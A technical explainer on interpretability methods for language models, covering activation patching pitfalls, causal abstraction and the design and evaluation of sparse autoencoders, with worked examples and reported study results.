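A component's effect depends on the state of the others, and self-repair is one case of this wider problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two mediators, which are components that carry part of an input's effect to the output. The researchers gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured the average logit of endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. To ablate an MLP layer, they replaced its output with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01.

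| MLP layers ablated | Fall in the metric |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.374 |
| Layer 2 | 0.517 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 1.107 |

The separate effects add up to 0.891, which is 0.216 less than the joint effect. Removing layer 2 has an effect of 0.517 when layer 1 is intact, but 0.733 when layer 1 has already been removed. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

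Ablating two layers together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. For layers 0 and 1, it is 0.286 smaller. Layer 1 relies on layer 0's output, so ablating layer 0 already destroys some of what layer 1 contributes.

#### Why restoring and damaging disagree

The same arithmetic explains the difference between restoring a clean activation and damaging one. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the metric when the rest of the model is in state $r$ and the component is in state $m$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

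$$\text{damage} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0), \qquad \text{restore} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

and the interaction is exactly the first minus the second. It measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model has the clean input.

In GPT-2 small, this interaction can be larger than the effect itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted versions. Restoring name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while damaging the head lowered it by only 0.294. For induction head 5.5, restoring raised it by 0.020 and damaging lowered it by 1.082. Head 9.9 therefore ranks first by restoration and twelfth by damage, while head 5.5 ranks nineteenth and second. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who ran only one would describe a different circuit depending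 on which one they ran.

The interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers' response is. If the two effects add in the later layers, the interaction is zero. Choosing very similar prompts makes it smaller. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the researchers only swapped the names, compared with 0.509 for the three-name prompts. But similar prompts also hide some components. With the names swapped, both prompts still repeat a name, and ranking by damage leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

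This also limits what researchers can learn from testing their methods on transformers compiled from known programs. In a collection of 129 such programs, 99 had no measurable interaction anywhere. A search method can do perfectly on those 99 and still fail on a trained language model.

Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Whether those heads help or harm therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

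The results also suggest that the label "backup" fits some heads better than others. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 behaved more like a backup, as its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed.

Since testing every subset of heads is impractical, Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting interactions as findings in their own right. A large interaction indicates that a component's score depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign is a clue to the component's role.

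### States the network never produces

Patching combines activations from two runs, which may create a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simple geometry. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

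Grant and colleagues also found the problem in practice when they tested three ways of altering activations: shifting them by the average difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by training. Each produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, multiplied some latents' values by up to 15.

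A patching result can be valid even if it relies on an unnatural activation. For example, adding $v$ to the input of a weight matrix $W$ does not change the output if $Wv = 0$. A change is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. If that pathway produces the predicted answer, the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis even though the model normally uses another pathway. The change may also alter the model's behaviour in situations the researcher does not test.

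Whether a deviation matters therefore depends on the claim. A deviation that a later layer cancels doesn't undermine a claim about the model's final answer, but it could mislead someone studying the layers in between.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations while training the swaps. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. The penalty reduces all deviations, harmless or not, so it makes a false confirmation less likely but does not rule one out.

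### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a head or a layer, such as the one direction that carries a particular piece of information. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, they move the activation from run B along $v$ until its component in that direction matches run A:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can give a convincing result in a place that the model does not use. A case with two numbers is enough to see why. Let the activation be $(x, y)$. The first number differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts:

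- Run A gives (1, 0) and run B gives (−1, 0).
- Copying the whole activation from A to B gives (1, 0). Since $y$ is still 0, the answer does not change.
- Patching only along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (0, 1). Now $y$ is 1, and the answer changes.

The diagonal differs between the prompts because of $x$ and influences the answer because of $y$, but on ordinary inputs nothing connects the two. MLP layers have many directions that could serve as $x$. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

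Training a direction to change the answer can easily produce such a combination. Makelov and colleagues did this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes almost nothing to the "Mary and John" circuit, and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. According to their figures, quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. Checking how far the patch moves the activation would not catch this, because patching one direction never moves it further than copying the whole activation would.

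If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching everything at the same site, that is a warning sign of an illusion, but it does not prove one. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with this property that they considered genuine, and they supported that judgment with further experiments on how the model used the direction. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to such illusions than directions among MLP neurons.

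The two-number example could also be read as a layer that carries the information twice, in two copies that cancel. Later layers use $y$, which is proportional to the component along (1, 1) minus the component along (1, −1), and both components differ between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. But even if the pair exists, its net effect on ordinary inputs is zero, so it does not help explain the model's ordinary answers.

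#### Finding a fact and editing it

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing. After using patching to locate facts in certain MLP layers, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts by altering the weights of one such layer. Their edit was of rank one, which means that it adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix:

$$W' = W + u k^{\top}$$

After the edit, an input along $k$ produces some extra output along $u$, while an input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the location patching identified for a fact did not predict where edits succeeded, although it should if patching shows where the model stores the fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, the edits worked whether or not the fact was present in the weights.

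Makelov and colleagues point out that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which puts the new answer into a layer that never stored the old one, so a successful edit is not good evidence that the layer stored the fact. They also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. This would be expected if the edit had only added a new answer to a particular kind of prompt, although it could have other causes.

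### More than one explanation can fit

The problems so far concern whether a component plays the role that an experiment suggests. Even without these problems, several explanations may fit the results equally well. A precise account of what it means for an algorithm to explain a network helps show how this can happen.

Causal abstraction provides one. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and assigns part of the network's activations to each variable. For the prompt about Dallas, the algorithm might set the variable "state" to Texas and then look up its capital. The researcher then copies the activations assigned to "state" from a run about Oakland into the run about Dallas. With "state" changed to California, the algorithm outputs "Sacramento". If the network's answer matches the algorithm's output for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.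 In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps that match.

Distributed alignment search, the training method that Makelov and colleagues used to find their directions, learns the map. Following the description by Grant and colleagues, a swap replaces the target run's activation $h_{\text{target}}$ with

$$\hat{h} = A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,A(h_{\text{target}}) + D\,A(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

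The function $A$ converts an activation to new coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. The selected coordinates take their values from the source run, and the rest take theirs from the target run. The inverse $A^{-1}$ then converts the combined coordinates back into an ordinary activation. Training adjusts $A$ until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed.

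This definition allows more than one algorithm to pass. For example, a tiny network should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its only hidden unit adds the inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs 1 if the sum is 1. One researcher might say that the network counts how many inputs are 1 and checks whether the count is one. Another might say that it computes two yes-or-no variables, "at least one" and "both", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Both accounts correctly predict what happens when you copy the hidden unit's value from one run to another. Separating the second researcher's variables completely would require a state in which "both" is true and "at least one" is false, and the hidden unit has no value for that state.

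Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in 2025 by training small networks on logical functions and listing all the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the same task share few connections, which suggests that several circuits can reproduce a larger model's behaviour too.

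#### Limiting the map

The freedom to choose the map makes patching results even less conclusive. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can match any algorithm to a neural network.

In the last step of a swap, after the coordinates are mixed, $A^{-1}$ turns each combination of variable values into an activation. With no limit on its complexity, it can map each combination separately to an activation from which the network happens to produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The swaps then succeed because of the map, so a perfect score gives almost no information about the network.

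Requiring the map to be linear removes most of this freedom, since a linear map cannot treat every combination as a special case. A wrong algorithm can then fail the test. But the requirement assumes that networks store information linearly, so the right algorithm would also fail if the network stored a variable nonlinearly. Requiring linearity also doesn't rule out every misleading result, because the illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear.

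Some further restrictions deal with the remaining loopholes:

- The researcher should fit the map on some prompts and test it on others, preferably with different wording, so that it cannot succeed by memorising cases.
- The swapped activations should stay close to ones that the network produces by itself.
- The same search on a network with random weights should do much worse. If it does equally well, the map is probably doing the work.
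- The account should predict something beyond the final answer, such as which earlier heads write the variable and which later heads read it.

With these restrictions, a high score supports the narrower claim that the algorithm matches the network at this site, for this kind of map, on prompts like these. More than one algorithm may still score highly. In the tiny network above, no swap between ordinary runs can distinguish the count from the two yes-or-no variables, but predicting what the network will do doesn't require distinguishing them.

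## Sparse autoencoders: splitting an activation into parts that can be labelled

Patching and alignment search start from a researcher's guess about which component or variable matters. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions from recorded activations without such a guess, and researchers try to label the directions afterwards.

### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE is trained for one site in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Let $x$ be an activation vector from that site. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder converts $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the latents:

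$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or on at some positive strength. The vectors $b_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, a learned vector of length 1. All the directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

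$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every latent and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. The language model's own weights stay as they are. (A transcoder, the tool behind circuit tracing, has much the same design but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input.)

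The dictionary has more directions than $x$ has dimensions, because the superposition hypothesis implies that the model stores more features than dimensions. Many combinations of directions therefore add up to the same $x$, and sparsity narrows them down. Stronger algorithms exist for finding sparse combinations, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

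The loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful or how the model uses $x$ afterwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single latent, but the dictionary would be useless.

### An example in two dimensions

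Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Let the encoder use the same directions and no constants, so that $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x)$. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5.

| Activation | Before ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
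| $2d_1$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | $2d_1$, exact |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $0.5(d_1 + d_2)$, half the length |

In the second row, each latent should be 1, but the other direction lowers it by 0.5. A trained SAE can avoid this because its encoder doesn't have to use the same directions as its decoder. If the encoder's directions for the first two latents were (1, 0.58) and (0, 1.15), both latents would be 1, and the SAE would rebuild this sum with zero error and a penalty of $2\lambda$.

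Now add a fourth latent whose direction is $d_1 + d_2$, which also has length 1. It can rebuild the sum alone, with a value of 1. The error is again zero, but only one latent is active and the penalty is just $\lambda$. (The SAE also has to switch off latents 1 and 2, which would otherwise add their 0.5s. Keeping only the largest latent does this, and still gives the right result for $2d_1$.)

So if $d_1$ stands for "red" and $d_2$ for "triangle", sparsity favours a latent for "red triangle", even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents as separate parts but 100 as combinations, so the problem tends to get worse as dictionaries grow and have room for more combinations.

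It is harder to tell when a compound is a mistake. In the first dataset used for the blog post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, every data point combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features at equal strength, and the SAEs mostly learned directions close to the pairs. A commenter objected that all of these points lay on the diagonals between the original axes, so the pairs were the natural description of the data, and the author agreed. An SAE is trained only on activations, which may not show whether the model treats "red triangle" as one thing or two.

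### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion recorded activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents, many of which were much easier to describe than the neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023.

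It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

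A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, in which only 7% of the latents were dead. To measure what the reconstruction leaves out, they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. Its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

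### Other ways to keep latents sparse

The L1 penalty is meant to keep few latents active, but it also grows with the value of each one, so it makes active latents too small. In the two-dimensional example, the best value for latent 1 on the activation $2d_1$ minimises $(2 - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, that value is 1.8, not 2. This effect is called shrinkage, and most later designs avoid it by choosing the active latents in another way.

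The table applies four rules to two tokens and four latents. The first row shows the values the encoder computes before any rule is applied.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1.5, −1 | 1, 0.4, 0.2, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 3, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, two per token | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 3, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0, 0 |

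**TopK**, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer needs a penalty, so there is no shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. But every token gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

**BatchTopK**, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removes that restriction by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. In their results, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the marker that opens every text, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. The design is still in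 use, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold stay unchanged and the rest become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced these SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* and explained their advantage over ReLU. An encoder often computes a small positive value for a latent that should be off, like the stray 0.5s in the example above. A ReLU SAE can remove these values by lowering the latent's constant, but this also lowers its correct values, while a threshold removes only the small ones. The loss penalises the number of active latents (the L0 penalty) rather than the sum of their values. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves this loss unchanged, so standard training cannot adjust the thresholds. The researchers instead estimate the effect of moving a threshold from activations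 close to it.

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are close in quality. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK with the same number of active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only in the sparsest setting.

None of them changes the preference for compounds, which comes from sparsity itself. **Matryoshka SAEs** try to counter it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the matching female-words latent no longer responded to it. The direction of the "Lily" latent can include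 whatever "female" would have contributed, so the SAE needs only one active latent instead of two. This is called absorption, and it creates an exception that the general latent's label would not mention. A related problem, splitting, occurs when specific latents replace a general one entirely, as when an SAE has latents for commas and full stops but none for punctuation.

A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time:

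$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|^2$$

The set $M$ might contain 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The full loss also has a small term to prevent dead latents. The first 100 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest. This favours general latents, and a general latent has to stay active on "Lily" because a specific latent further down the list cannot replace it. In a test on artificial data with known features, an ordinary SAE's general latents switched off when a more specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction is slightly worse. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design greatly reduces absorption, splitting and compounds on a standard benchmark but does not eliminate them.

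### Putting labels on latents

Training produces numbered latents without names. The simplest way to name one is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages on which the latent is most active. For latent 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, nearly all of these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the latent also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so reading only the strongest examples makes a latent look more specific than it is. The latent also responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

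Researchers can also label a latent by its effect on the output. Multiplying its direction by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits shows which tokens it would make more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) shows a latent that makes "food", "Foods", "consumer" and "products" more likely and is active on a passage about heating starch. This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the direction, so it is only a rough guide for latents in early layers.

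Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers use language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record when each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
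3. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, and test whether it can use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages.

The test has several versions. In detection, the scorer predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, which is older and more expensive, it predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. When people rated the descriptions of 81 latents, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

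The choice of passages affects the label. Descriptions based only on the passages that activated the latent most strongly were concise, but did worse on passages where it was weakly active. Descriptions based on the whole range of activation covered more cases, but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that concentrates on passages where the latent is active can also fail to detect that a label is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because the test put little weight on other uses of "stop", which left the latent inactive.

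A latent with a low score can still have a clear role. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of the input, but made the model produce words related to reputation. They therefore added a test that amplifies a latent and checks whether the scorer can connect the resulting text to the description. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones.

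#### How much the score depends on the procedure

Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs and choose latents to study. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent kept its score when they changed factors that should matter little. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions.

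Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is how much scores differ between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much one latent's score varies when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores. Below 0.5 counts as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

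| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The random draw is the most worrying row, because the draws differ only by chance. On simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. There is more reason for scores to change with the collection of text, because some latents may really be specific to, say, computer code. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

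The design of the SAE affected scores much less than the procedure did. Design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in scores, and in that case the collection of text accounted for 50%. So if two papers report different scores for two designs, the procedure may well be the reason.

Average scores were much steadier than those of individual latents. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections of text. The descriptions also remained similar when the scores changed, so the results cast more doubt on the scores than on the labels. The ICC can be low simply because the latents are about equally easy to describe, which leaves little difference between them to measure. The study used one scorer, one layer in each model and at most 267 latents per condition. Even so, a latent selected for its high score is worth scoring again on a new draw.

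### What a label establishes

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and treat a label as a hypothesis. They consider a few selected examples weak evidence for the label, and successful predictions on new passages, both where the latent is active and where it is inactive, moderate evidence. For strong evidence, the label should also survive deliberate attempts to find counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones.

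A label that passes all of these tests describes when one direction tends to be active. If the Golden Gate latent is on, the text is probably about the bridge or something like it. An inactive latent is weaker evidence that its concept is absent, because absorption can leave a latent off when the concept is present. A good label also doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got similar labelling scores from SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random ones.

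The regularity also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. That takes an intervention, and the cleanest one changes only the latent's contribution to the activation:

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Here $z_i'$ is the latent's new value. This edit keeps the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Running the model on an edited reconstruction instead would remove that part, so some of the measured effect would come from the SAE's errors rather than the latent.

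## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the model's own features

Nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. The closest test is to build artificial activations from features they choose and count how many the SAE finds.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. To make an activation, they picked about 20 features at random, gave each a strength, and added them up. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. Matching these numbers to the data favours the SAEs, since nobody knows the right numbers for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

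| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The uneven data is closer to what researchers see in practice. Its most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and its rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction. TopK found about five times as many features as the others, but its explained variance was no higher.

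Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones. The loss is an average over activations, so a feature that rarely appears has little effect on it. In this data, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, so an SAE can reduce its loss substantially by reconstructing those and neglecting the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset, which had correlated features. But on real activations, it did no better than the other designs against the random controls described below.

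I would not assume the 7–9% applies to language models, because their features could be harder or easier to recover. The features in the main experiment appeared independently of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder. But their data also had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have one active latent for every 14. If that ratio is roughly right for the model's own features, they should interfere with each other less. The experiment does show that a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

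### Dictionaries with random parts

With real activations, researchers can compare a trained SAE with one that had little chance to learn the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such controls on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each latent stays random, apart from an adjustable threshold, and the directions learn.
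- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The controls scored about as well as the fully trained SAEs on the usual tests. They reached 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing (here, predicting a concept from a single latent), and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. An edit succeeds if, for example, it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. If these tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher than the controls.

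These scores do not all come from the same control, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The controls are also less random than they sound. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the variation in real activations. In the soft-frozen control, the cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. This freedom does not seem to explain the result. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing stayed at 0.64 and editing at 0.68.

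Training does help. In 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a control, across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. Most random latents also lacked good labels, since only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. But the trained SAEs' margins are small. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a respectable probing score is weak evidence without a control. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

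A 2025 study by Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even from transformers with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so the latents cannot be features it acquired in training. They presumably reflect patterns in the text, because even random weights turn similar inputs into similar activations.

Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied image models, matching groups of latents to labels that people had already given to pictures, such as a bird's belly pattern. They then changed only that attribute in a picture, for example from solid to striped, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they tried, only the quality of the matches and the latents' response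 to these changes reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so they were not always more interpretable.

### Training the same SAE twice

Training an SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the latents were the model's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of latents recurred between two runs on Llama 3 8B.

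Delisle and Tan looked at which latents fail to recur from one run to another. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents by this ranking had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

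They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that some models produce at a few positions. Because of these values, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lies along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild one direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0):

- One latent with direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with a value of 10.
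- Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also rebuild it, each with a value of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel.

Many other combinations work equally well. TopK limits only how many latents are active, so it does not favor any of these solutions, and each run produces a different set. If a researcher removes one latent of the pair, the other still contributes (5, −3.75). The second coordinate should be 0, and this error can disrupt the model, which makes the removed latent look important. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

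An L1 penalty discourages such pairs, because their values add up to 12.5 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. The SAEs still used many latents only partly aligned with the dominant direction, but these were now mostly the same in each run. Later designs dropped the L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage, and they seem to have lost this consistency as a result.

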